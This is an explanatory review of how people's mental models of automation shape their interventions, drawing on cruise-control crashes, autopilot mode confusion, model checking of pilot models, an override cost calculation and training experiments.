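# How operators' understanding of automation affects their interventions in aviation, medical devices and automated vehicles

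## What does it mean to understand how an automated system works?

Automation now handles much of the routine control of aircraft, medical devices and cars. This equipment senses its surroundings and acts on them by rules that engineers wrote in advance. A person usually remains in charge. Airline pilots supervise an autopilot, and nurses supervise pumps that meter drugs into a vein. Some people with diabetes wear an automated insulin delivery system, in which an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the dose from an insulin pump, partly or wholly without the user. Many new cars offer partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The makers of all these systems count on the person to step in when the rules do not suit the situation.

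Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying operators' understanding of automation in the late 1970s, when airlines were automating the cockpit. Casner and Hutchins (2019) recall in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* that the new equipment sometimes surprised pilots, and that pilots needed to know more about how it worked than anyone had expected in order to predict what it would do next. The question of how much such knowledge changes what people do also applies to clinicians, patients and drivers. Most of the terms needed to discuss it can be explained using an ordinary car.

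### A cruise control that does not brake

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set, slows when necessary to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and speeds up again when the lane clears. Suppose a driver has set 90 km/h and is following a van at 70. The van swerves into the next lane, and a broken-down car is stopped ahead. According to Volvo Cars' *Change of target and automatic braking with the Adaptive Cruise Control*, a page of the S90 manual, the cruise control brakes for the stationary car only below about 30 km/h. Above that speed it does not respond to the car and returns to the stored speed, so here it would accelerate towards the obstacle until the driver braked.

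Ford chose a similar rule with a different threshold. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, examined two fatal 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the threshold as 62 mph. At long range, the sensors more easily mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily disrupts surrounding traffic. The rule treats a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so it does not apply to a car that they tracked while it braked to a halt. Volvo Cars' *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, written for the newer, electric EX90, still includes a warning about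 stationary queues at high speed.

An automated system's operating logic is the set of rules by which it senses, decides, changes mode and acts, including the conditions under which it does nothing. For example, some cars are designed not to brake in certain situations, which drivers can easily mistake for a malfunction.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Ford's BlueCruise, which adds steering to cruise control, has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. In hands-free mode, a driver who lets go of the wheel gets no warning as long as the camera detects that his eyes are on the road. In hands-required mode, he gets a visual warning after 15 seconds. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, BlueCruise switches from hands-free to hands-required mode by itself. A driver who misses the new icon is then in mode confusion, which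 means he believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system works, which the person uses to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A driver who has watched the cruise control brake behind slowing traffic for a year may well conclude that it brakes for anything in front. That model fits every journey until the car approaches a broken-down vehicle and the cruise control does not brake. The result is an automation surprise, an event in which the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something expected. NHTSA collected 2,004 non-crash reports about Ford vehicles and found a trend of complaints that the cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. Owners often described the lack of braking as unexpected. These complaints show that such surprises happen,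 but not how often.

An intervention is any operator action that changes what the automation is doing, from adjusting a setting, such as the following distance, to switching it off. An override is an intervention that replaces the automation's action or recommendation with the operator's own, as when a driver presses the accelerator while the cruise control is slowing the car. Hyundai's *Before using driver assistance system* lists the driver's steering, braking and acceleration as inputs that may override the system. In a takeover, the operator resumes manual control, whether or not the system requested it. A driver who brakes and steers around a broken-down car without being prompted has taken over. Over-reliance means leaving the automation in charge when the operator should step in, as when the driver waits for the cruise control to brake for the broken-down car. Under-reliance means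 stepping in when the automation would have done better alone. A driver who brakes hard whenever the van ahead slows slightly is probably under-relying on the cruise control.

The NTSB found that Ford's owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph threshold. Mopar's *CRUISE CONTROL SYSTEMS*, from the 2022 Wagoneer manual, is more explicit and lists a stopped vehicle in a traffic jam among the things the system does not react to. Owners may still miss such a warning. The Daily Herald, reporting on the Ford crashes in 2026, relayed the concern that many owners do not read the manual from cover to cover.

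However, both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), so the two crashes should not be blamed on ignorance of the rule. The investigators attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction and over-reliance, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol impairment as well. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds before the crash. Knowing the rule might have persuaded him to look up more often during the journey, but it could not have helped him in those five seconds.

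### What a mental model contains

Researchers still quote the definition of "mental model" that Rouse and Morris gave in *On Looking into the Black Box* (1985), after noticing that people in many fields used the term but very few defined it. They defined a mental model by its uses, as whatever mechanism lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and why it is in its present state, and predict its future states. A driver with a good model of the Ford can describe what the cruise control is for, explain why the car has just slowed, and predict that at 70 mph it will not slow for a car that has been stationary in the lane all along. Prediction matters most for intervention because people control a system by repeatedly watching, judging and acting, and a false prediction directly affects that loop. A driver who can explain only afterwards why the car did not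 brake cannot use the explanation to intervene in time.

Rouse and Morris admitted that their definition does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general, but it does restrict the term to knowledge that serves those three uses. The definition does not require mental calculation, so a driver who remembers the 65 mph rule has part of a mental model.

People's mental models are usually partial, and a false one can work well for a long time. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, repeats the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of people who clear a calculator many more times than necessary. The habit always gives the right result, so nothing corrects the belief behind it. UC Irvine's teaching notes *Mental models* distinguish functional models, which are good enough for everyday use, from structural models, which suit breakdowns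 but are hard to acquire through use alone. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues first defined a mental model as an understanding of how something works, according to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*. After a field study with eight operators of petrochemical control panels, they added how it fails and what workarounds exist.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Rouse and Morris separated knowledge of why a system exists, how it operates, what it is doing and what it looks like. Casner and Hutchins, writing about cars, separated the functions on offer, the engineering logic behind them and their limitations, and they set all of these apart from the button-pushing that manuals teach. Between them these schemes yield five things that an operator may know or fail to know:

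- The purpose: what the system is for. Adaptive cruise control exists to hold a speed and a gap, not to prevent collisions.
- The rules: its operating logic. Above 65 mph the Ford does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving.
- The limits: conditions in which the equipment does its job badly, whatever the rules. Ford warns that its collision warning and emergency braking have trouble detecting vehicles without tail lights at night.
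- The present state: the current mode, the set speed, whether the sensors have found the vehicle ahead. This can change from one second to the next.
- The steps: which buttons to press, and in what order.

The steps are by far the easiest to learn. A driver can learn in ten minutes to switch the cruise control on, set a speed, choose a gap and cancel with the brake pedal. He can then do this faultlessly for years without knowing any of the rules that determine when the car brakes. Sometimes he does not even know the function. Casner and Hutchins cite a survey by McDonald and colleagues in which, for some functions, a fifth of drivers did not know whether their own car had them. They also point out that "lane keeping" may mean a car that steers itself, one that pushes back when the driver drifts out of the lane, or one that only sounds a warning. A driver can press the right button without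 knowing which of these his car does.

A list of a system's limits is also no substitute for knowing the rules it follows. Casner and Hutchins read manuals that gave minimum speeds for switching systems on, different speeds at which systems drop out, and heights below which the sensors may miss a pedestrian. They expected drivers to remember such details poorly. Reasons are easier to remember, and in principle a driver who knows why Ford's cruise control disregards stationary objects at speed can work out that the tail of a queue and a parked lorry are equally dangerous, without having to recall either from a list.

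Operators need to know a system's current state as well as its rules. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars*, looked at the dashboards of several cars with partial automation. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering was switched on but no longer working properly, and a sound did not always accompany the change. They argue that most people assume a system that is on is working, or that they will be warned if it is not. A driver who knows that the car steers only while it detects the lane markings still has to notice the small grey symbol. Designers address this problem through transparency, which means displaying, during use, what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

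### How researchers measure understanding

Nobody can inspect a user's mental model directly. Norman distinguished between the system, the engineer's model of it, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. A study can produce only the last of these, and what researchers can infer about the user's model depends on the method they use.

Questionnaires are cheap to run, and questions with right and wrong answers give scores that researchers can compare across people. But a questionnaire covers only what the researcher thought to ask, and its questions can also give respondents information about the system. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that asking how fast a car can accelerate suggests to the respondent that acceleration is important.

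Prediction tasks come closer to what an intervention requires. The researcher describes a situation, such as approaching a stationary car at 70 mph, and asks what the system will do next. Rouse and Morris describe several experiments in which investigators compared people's predictions of a system's future states with the displayed states, and used regression to reconstruct a model that would produce those predictions. The reconstructed models differed systematically from the real system. Researchers can use such differences to identify where a person's understanding of the system is wrong.

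Researchers use simulator probes to question people during a task. The engineer Mica Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which the experimenter occasionally pauses the simulation and asks the operator what is going on. This mainly tests knowledge of the present state. A pilot could name the current mode at every pause without knowing what would make it change.

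To make a concept map, people sort cards or rate how closely pairs of ideas are related. Software such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network that the researcher can compare with an expert's. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, distinguish these methods, which capture how knowledge is organised, from rating scales, which capture beliefs and perceptions but little of the causal links between them. Researchers also use concept maps to study team mental models, which are team members' organised knowledge of their task and roles. They describe these models by how similar they are across members and how accurate they are.

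Some researchers infer operators' mental models from their behaviour rather than by asking them questions. In an experiment reported by Rouse and Morris, Kessel and Wickens trained some people to control a system by hand and others to monitor an automatic controller, then had both groups monitor the automatic controller. The people with manual training did better, and Kessel and Wickens concluded that the two groups had formed different mental models. That may be right, but performance also depends on eyesight, workload, stress and fatigue, so the result is weak evidence of a difference in mental models.

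Asking people how well they understand a system is weaker evidence than any of these, because introspection is unreliable. In one study, air traffic controllers had difficulty describing the "picture" of the traffic that they evidently used, so people can know more than they can put into words. In Rouse and Morris's own research, operators of a simulated industrial process described what they would do in a given situation and then did something else. Casner and Hutchins cite work at the University of Utah that found confusion about the names and functions of driver assistance even among drivers who reported understanding it well. The evidence against self-ratings is partly indirect, since the older studies concern how people describe what they do, not how they rate their understanding. But there is reason to expect high self-ratings from people with poor models, because a driver who has never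 encountered the stationary car has had no chance to discover what their model is missing.

### Pilots, clinicians, patients and drivers

The people who supervise automation are prepared for it in very different ways. Airlines at first put what pilots needed to know in the manual. Casner and Hutchins count 342 pages for the Boeing 727-200 in 1970, 1,500 for a typical 757 manual in 1983 and roughly 2,700 for the Airbus A320. Nobody could memorise that much, and the industry went on to teach crews how the automation works, how attention drifts when it is on, and how the job of flying had changed. Pilots who tended to trust the automation over their own judgement received "turn-it-off training". Casner and Hutchins credit these efforts with much of the fall in the airline crash rate in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because the two coincided while cockpits and regulations changed little. This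 timing suggests that the training helped but does not prove it.

Most drivers receive little if any training in partial automation, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), and a summary on the road-safety site Safe Home Alabama adds that they learn mainly by trial and error. That is a poor way to learn a rule that applies only when a stationary car appears at motorway speed. Clinicians train for years, but mostly in medicine rather than in using devices, and a nurse who moves to another ward may find a different make of pump there. Patients on automated insulin delivery normally get some instruction when they start, then use the device day and night, for far more hours than a pilot spends in any cockpit.

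The time available to act varies just as much. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a driver who sees a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead has a little over six seconds to react. Pilots may have minutes at cruising height but only seconds near the ground. A doctor can usually read a warning on a prescribing screen before responding, but a failing ventilator needs immediate attention. Insulin acts over hours, which gives a patient time to think but also means that the effects of a misjudged correction do not appear until well afterwards.

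Operators also differ in their authority to intervene. An airline captain has final responsibility for the flight and can check decisions with a second pilot, but since the 1980s some aircraft have had systems that prevent the crew from flying them into dangerous attitudes. A nurse can stop a pump but may need a prescriber's order to change the dose. A patient at home can override the device without permission, within the settings the maker and the clinic allow. A driver has full authority over the car and responsibility for it, but usually has no colleague to notice a mistake.

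Casner and Hutchins argue that no difference between pilots and drivers justifies leaving drivers untrained. They may be right, but the same training could achieve less for drivers, because airlines select their pilots and keep testing them. The comparison also covers only pilots and drivers. A nurse with six patients, or a parent correcting a child's insulin at 3 a.m., works in conditions that do not closely resemble those in a cockpit or a car.

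## How does a wrong mental model lead to a wrong intervention?

Nurses, parents and pilots supervise their equipment in very different conditions, but a false belief about the equipment leads each of them to a wrong intervention by much the same route. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered the field of system safety, describes that route using control theory. In her terms, a controller is anything that acts on a process to keep it within limits, whether a person or a device. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four conditions for control that he draws from her work:

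- Goal: the controller has objectives to meet and safety constraints to enforce.
- Action: the controller can affect the state of the process.
- Observability: the controller can find out what state the process is in.
- Model: the controller has, or contains, a model of the process.

The goal of a driver using adaptive cruise control is to make progress without hitting anything. He acts through the pedals and steering wheel and observes through the windscreen and dashboard. Dobbe adds that a human controller should also have a model of how the automation behaves. The driver therefore needs two models, one of how a car moves and brakes and one of what the cruise control will do. Thirty years of driving without cruise control will give him an excellent model of the car but not of the automation.

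Suppose a driver thinks that his cruise control brakes for anything in front. At 70 mph he sees a stationary car 200 metres ahead. He predicts that his own car will slow down, so he decides not to brake. He has seen the obstacle correctly, and his decision makes sense given his prediction, but the prediction is wrong. By the time he notices that the car isn't slowing, he has used up some of the distance he needed to stop.

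### Four kinds of control error

Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the process. Dobbe lists four control errors that can follow, and Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives the same four. Each has a counterpart among operators' interventions:

- Wrong action: a patient sees a high glucose reading and injects extra insulin with a pen, unaware that the pump has already raised its dose. Together the two doses may take his glucose too low.
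- Missing action: the driver never brakes for the stationary car.
- Wrong timing: the driver brakes, but only after waiting three seconds for the cruise control to do it. The wait uses up 94 of his 200 metres.
- Wrong duration: a pilot counters an unwanted movement of the controls, assumes that the fault has passed, and stops correcting too soon.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, may be a real case of a pilot misjudging how long automation would keep acting. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, the original version did this for 8.5 seconds at a time and repeated it while its triggering conditions held. A pilot who expects one such movement will correct for only one. Barshi, Degani and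 colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, report that the captain returned the stabiliser to its proper angle after each activation. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to prevent the final dive. Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed. But Barshi and colleagues also describe signs of severe stress in the first officer, so he may have corrected too little for reasons other than not knowing that MCAS would repeat its movement.

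The same control error can have several causes. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a guide to Leveson's method of hazard analysis, lists an inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect process model among the causes of unsafe control actions, along with missing or delayed feedback, faulty actuators and conflicting commands from another controller. The distracted driver in the San Antonio crash barely looked at the road in the final seconds, so observability failed regardless of what he knew about the cruise control. Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, can violate the action condition. The driver may realise at once that the road is clear, but van Paassen and colleagues say he has no quick way to override the braking.

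A better understanding of how the automation works directly fixes only the model condition. Dobbe's proposal that designers and operators periodically align their mental models also addresses that condition. To judge whether either would have prevented a particular error, an investigator has to establish what the operator believed and show that a correct belief would have led to a different action in time.

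### Comparing the device with the user's model of it

Engineers can look for harmful mismatches before an accident happens. One way is to describe the device and the user's model of it as state machines, then compare the two. A state machine is a list of states and the rules for which events move the system between them. This kind of description suits autopilots because, as Degani and Heymann note in *Pilot autopilot interaction*, more than 80% of the computer code in modern automatic flight control systems consists of logical statements.

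Let *s* be a state of the device and *x* an event, such as a button press or the aircraft's arrival at a certain altitude. The device then moves to a new state *f(s, x)*. The user's model has its own states, usually fewer, and its own rule *g* for moving between them. Let *h(s)* be the state in the user's model that corresponds to *s*. The user's model predicts the device correctly if

*h(f(s, x)) = g(h(s), x)*

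for every state the device can reach and every event that can happen there. The left side is where the device actually goes, translated into the user's terms, and the right side is where the user expects it to go. If the two sides differ for some state and event, the user is open to an automation surprise.

A user's model can leave out a lot and still pass this test. A driver does not need to know that his cruise control combines radar and camera data if this never changes what he should expect. Rushby (2002) argues in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* that a mental model should suppress details the operator does not need. It is hard to know which details those are, because an omission that does no harm in a thousand sequences of events may still matter in another.

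Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite description can reach. The usual alternative is to have test pilots fly a prototype in a simulator. Test pilots behave more like airline crews than any state machine does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby cites experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where a complete search of a simplified model generally found more faults than partial testing of the real system. He proposes using model checking alongside experiments with pilots.

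### How a pilot cancelled his own level-off

Rushby tried the method on an event from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. A separate setting, altitude capture, makes the aircraft stop climbing at the altitude the pilot has selected, but only if the pilot has armed it.

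The autopilot also has a pitch mode with a confusingly similar name, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. When the aircraft nears the target altitude with capture armed, the autopilot automatically enters ALT CAP and disarms the capture setting. Only ALT CAP will then stop the climb, so if the pilot selects another pitch mode, the aircraft keeps climbing past the target altitude.

In the simulator, a crew had levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered altitude capture mode (ALT CAP). A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, and the autopilot left ALT CAP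 for vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at that rate. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet, where it could have been in airspace assigned to another aircraft.

The captain's explanation was wrong too. The capture had armed, but his turn of the wheel had cancelled the level-off. If he kept his explanation, he would presumably check more carefully on the next flight that the capture was armed at the start of the climb. He would find it armed, and could then cancel the level-off again by turning the wheel.

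To represent the pilot, Rushby wrote a plausible mental model with a single fact in it: whether the aircraft will stop at the target. Arming the capture makes this true. It stays true until the aircraft arrives, unless the pilot disarms the capture himself. This model agrees with the autopilot as long as it predicts a level-off exactly when the capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP. The program found a sequence that broke the agreement in 0.24 seconds:

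| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed? | Does the pilot expect a level-off? | Will the aircraft level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The pilot's model is correct until the final event. Earlier in the climb, turning the wheel changes only how fast the aircraft reaches its target, so every adjustment confirms the model. Near the target, the same turn removes the limit.

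Watching the display more closely might not have prevented the error. A slide from UC San Diego, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, shows that the pilot looks at his instruments and reaches for the wheel, and the mode changes before he touches it. His reading was correct when he took it. Nobody can react to a new mode indication in a tenth of a second, but knowing the rule would have given him two other ways to avoid the error. He could have left the wheel alone close to the target altitude, or he could have looked again after turning it, since the aircraft still needed a little over ten seconds to reach 5,000 feet. The only sign of trouble was that a small window on the display, which had read ALT, was now blank, and a pilot has to know the rule to see why that matters.

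### Repairs that create new surprises

Leveson and the NASA researcher Everett Palmer had already analysed the same event by hand and suggested a repair. The autopilot would keep the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target, so that a change of pitch mode on the way could not cancel the capture. When Rushby put this repair into his specification, the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot now dropped the target, but the pilot's model still included it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other design goals.

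Rushby next let altitude hold suspend the capture without cancelling it. The program then found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during the level-off would think the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that phase, and the two machines then agreed in all seven reachable states. No run took longer than a quarter of a second. But Rushby did not know whether his specification matched the real autopilot, so the later surprises are faults in his simplified design and may never have existed in an aircraft.

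He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. This produced many errors. He then added a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the pilot's belief was correct after each of his own actions, even if he had forgotten the setting in between.

Drivers commonly forget in this way too. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites research in which up to a third of drivers had at some stage forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was engaged. A light should help them, but Rushby's result probably overstates how much. In his rules the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, so nothing can change in between, as it did in the NASA simulator. *Example of a Complementary Use of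 Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with a simulation in which events unfold over time, which is better suited to such problems.

### When knowing the rules is not enough to predict

Sometimes an operator could memorise every rule and still be unable to predict what the device will do. Barshi and colleagues found this when they drew part of the 737 MAX's trim system as a state machine. If the autopilot moves the stabiliser the wrong way and forces the nose down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the control column, which operates a cut-out switch under the cockpit floor. Boeing disabled that switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back. Whether pulling back stops the stabiliser therefore depends on which system is moving it.

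The pilot may not be able to tell which of the two is moving the stabiliser, so the system can look random to him even though its designer can predict it completely. In the notation above, two states of the device correspond to one state in the user's model, but the device responds differently to the same event in each, so no rule *g* can be right for both. Barshi and colleagues suggest making the difference visible through a prominent mode display, an alert or education. Education could teach pilots that pulling back might fail and what to do next, but they would still need to be shown which system was acting.

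A specification can also be ambiguous about how the device itself behaves. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities that could confuse the driver of an automated system. They found 23 transitions that violated determinism, which they traced to three major ambiguities. Two manufacturers could follow such a specification and build systems that behave differently, and a driver who had learned one would have a wrong model of the other. They also found 52 transitions, some of which may be among the 23, that violated at least one property meant to ensure that the interface shows the driver what state the system is in.

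All these analyses depend on the researcher's model of the user. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* describes formal verification as proof about an appropriately scaled model of a system. Real operators differ from the model and from one another. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the case, so no single state machine could represent all those pilots. Rushby chose his mental model because it was plausible, and he acknowledges that his method cannot detect problems that arise when an operator struggles to recall the right model or has too much to attend to.

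A mismatch found this way is therefore good evidence that a design can mislead someone who thinks as the researcher supposed, but it does not show how often people will be misled. Finding no mismatch is weaker evidence still. Shaikh and Krishnan, who modelled tired drivers in a convoy, note that their program can show a system to be safe only within the number of steps it has searched.

### When is an override worth its cost?

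A state machine shows whether an operator's prediction is right. The decision to override also depends on what is at stake, because overriding has its own drawbacks. A driver who brakes unnecessarily disrupts the traffic behind, and a nurse who stops a pump interrupts treatment.

Let *p* be the chance that the automation copes with the situation, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of overriding. Leaving the automation in charge costs *(1 − p)L* on average. If an override always prevents the loss, the operator should override when

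*(1 − p)L > c*

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rule. If *L* = 100 and *c* = 5, overriding is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.95. The automation always handles situation A, which makes up 95% of cases. It handles situation B, the other 5%, only 80% of the time. Its overall reliability is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

An operator who knows only this overall figure expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1 by leaving the automation alone and 5 by overriding it, so he never overrides. That is the best he can do with what he knows. An operator who can recognise B expects to lose 20 there if she does nothing, so she overrides in B but not in A.

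| What the operator does | Average loss per case |
|---|---|
| Never overrides | 1.00 |
| Always overrides | 5.00 |
| Overrides only in B | 0.25 |
| Confuses the two and overrides only in A | 5.75 |

An operator who recognises B cuts the average loss by three-quarters without any change to the automation. One who mistakes A for B and B for A does worse than one who overrides every time, so a confident false model can lead to greater losses than having no model. Knowing the automation's operating logic can help an operator tell A from B in advance. Experience alone mostly teaches operators how reliable the automation is overall, because B is rare and the automation copes with most instances of it.

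Ignorance can also lead to under-reliance. If the loss from a failure were 1,000 instead of 100, the operator who knew only the overall reliability would expect to lose 10 by doing nothing. He would therefore override every time and lose 5, although the automation would have worked without him in 99% of cases. The operator who recognises B would still lose only 0.25 on average. Recognising B therefore corrects under-reliance when the loss is 1,000, just as it corrects over-reliance when the loss is 100.

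She does have to recognise B accurately. With *L* back at 100, suppose she spots every B but also mistakes some instances of A for B. Because A is 19 times as common, she only has to override needlessly in about 16% of A cases to lose as much on average as the operator who never overrides. A vague warning that the automation "may not work in all conditions" could easily cause that many needless overrides.

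The calculation also assumes that every override succeeds in time. If half of the overrides in B came too late to prevent the loss, the knowledgeable operator's average loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. If three-quarters came too late, it would reach 1.0, and she would do no better than an operator who did not know about B.

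## Does teaching people how a system works change how they operate it?

An operator who can recognise situation B loses far less than one who knows only the automation's overall reliability, but it is unclear whether teaching can give operators this ability. Comparing people who already know a system well with people who don't cannot answer this, because the knowledgeable ones may also be more experienced or more careful. Researchers have to decide who learns what, preferably at random, and then observe everyone operating the same equipment. The main experiments of this kind used simulated devices and plants, and their results conflict.

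### A control panel from Star Trek

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught forty people to make one of four lights flash on a panel that also had a power switch, a selector knob and two push buttons. Everyone learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied an account of the panel's inner workings, borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a starship's phasers. Power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators, and the knob selected which accumulator fed the phasers. These learners had to pass a quiz on the account, but the account did not explain how a booster or an accumulator works.

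People who had learned an account of how the system worked took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 seconds for those who learned by rote. Over three later tests, the last a week afterwards, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the rote learners. But learning the account took about 19 minutes and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so it did not shorten the training overall.

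Learning how the device worked made little difference in normal operation. A week later, rote learners carried out the two normal procedures correctly 95% and 87% of the time, compared with 99% and 97% for people who had been taught how it worked. The gap was much wider when a malfunction allowed a shortcut. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately included useless steps in four procedures. For example, if the booster fails, its light stays dark when the power comes on and neither accumulator can charge, but the taught procedure still had people select an accumulator and press the firing button before reporting the fault. After a week, people who had been taught how the device worked skipped the useless steps in 48% of the trials where they could, compared with 16% for rote learners.

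The account also made one error more common. People who had studied it were more likely to infer wrongly that the device could not work and to report a fault without pressing the firing button to check. This made up 28% of their errors, or roughly 49 cases. The rote learners made many more errors overall, but only 5% of those errors, roughly 15 cases, were of this kind.

In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the account needed an average of 7.4 actions to first make the light flash, using a route that takes at least seven. Four of the other five began with the other accumulator, which takes at least five actions, and they needed 26. When the malfunctions began, people with the account averaged 9.2 actions per fault on the first run, and those without it averaged 23.1. By the third run, the group without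 the account averaged 8.2, so practice had made up for not having it. Practice cannot replace the account when a fault is rare and dangerous, as with the broken-down car, because the driver does not get three attempts.

### A plant where theory did not help

*The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) found no such benefit. Participants controlled PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process. They supervised the flow of fluid through a series of tanks connected by valves, and tried to produce as much as possible while valves and other parts failed (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990, *Process*). One group received only minimal instructions. The second also received operating procedures, the third also received the principles that govern how the plant behaves over time, and the fourth received all three.

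A written test at the end showed that the instruction had changed what people knew, but the instruction did not affect how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures did keep the plant more stable. Morris (1983), in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, concluded that the principles had no apparent effect on performance. She recommended using theory judiciously in training and helping operators use the knowledge they already have. Jelsma and Bijlstra took these and related studies to suggest that traditional operator training overemphasizes theory.

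The written test showed that the participants had learned something about the principles from the lessons, but they still did not control the plant any better.

### Six hours on a spacecraft's life support

*Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) uses automation that is closer to an autopilot or an insulin pump, because it runs by itself until something fails. In the paper's simulation of a spacecraft cabin, automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. The operator watches, and takes manual control of one or more of these subsystems when a fault occurs.

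Twenty-five students and staff at the University of Hull, most of them engineers or scientists, trained for about six hours each. Thirteen learned to follow the procedures in a fault-finding guide. If asked how the subsystems affected each other, their instructor replied that following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage the system. The other twelve practised the same faults, but had to predict what each fault would do to the cabin and explain afterwards what had happened. Their instructor challenged any answer that did not fit how the system worked. Both groups could consult the guide during the tests.

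The hardest faults disabled both a controller and the panel for overriding it, and nobody could repair them. If the cooler and the temperature panel both fail, for example, an operator who knows that liquid nitrogen lowers the cabin temperature can cool the cabin by letting nitrogen in. Neither group had practised such a fault, so they had to work out what to do.

The analysis covers only the 17 people who returned for a second test eight months later. Seven had been trained on the system and ten on procedures.

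| Measure | System training | Procedure training |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hardest faults, first test (out of 6) | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| The same, eight months later | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Time that cabin conditions were out of limits, both tests | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Manual actions per minute in the hardest faults, first test | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Scheduled tank readings missed in the hardest faults, both tests | 31.0% | 8.8% |
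| Time to identify a fault, first test | 109 s | 92 s |
| The same, eight months later | 113 s | 131 s |

System training clearly improved understanding. In the first test, it also made people intervene more than three times as often during the hardest faults, but the difference in how well they controlled the cabin was small and not statistically significant. Sauer and colleagues found that system-trained operators switched more subsystems to manual than they could manage and sometimes intervened without good reason. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but they did not measure confidence.

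The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real improvement in control. The statistical power of its analyses ranged from 0.12 to 0.52, so even the most powerful had only about an even chance of detecting the effect being tested.

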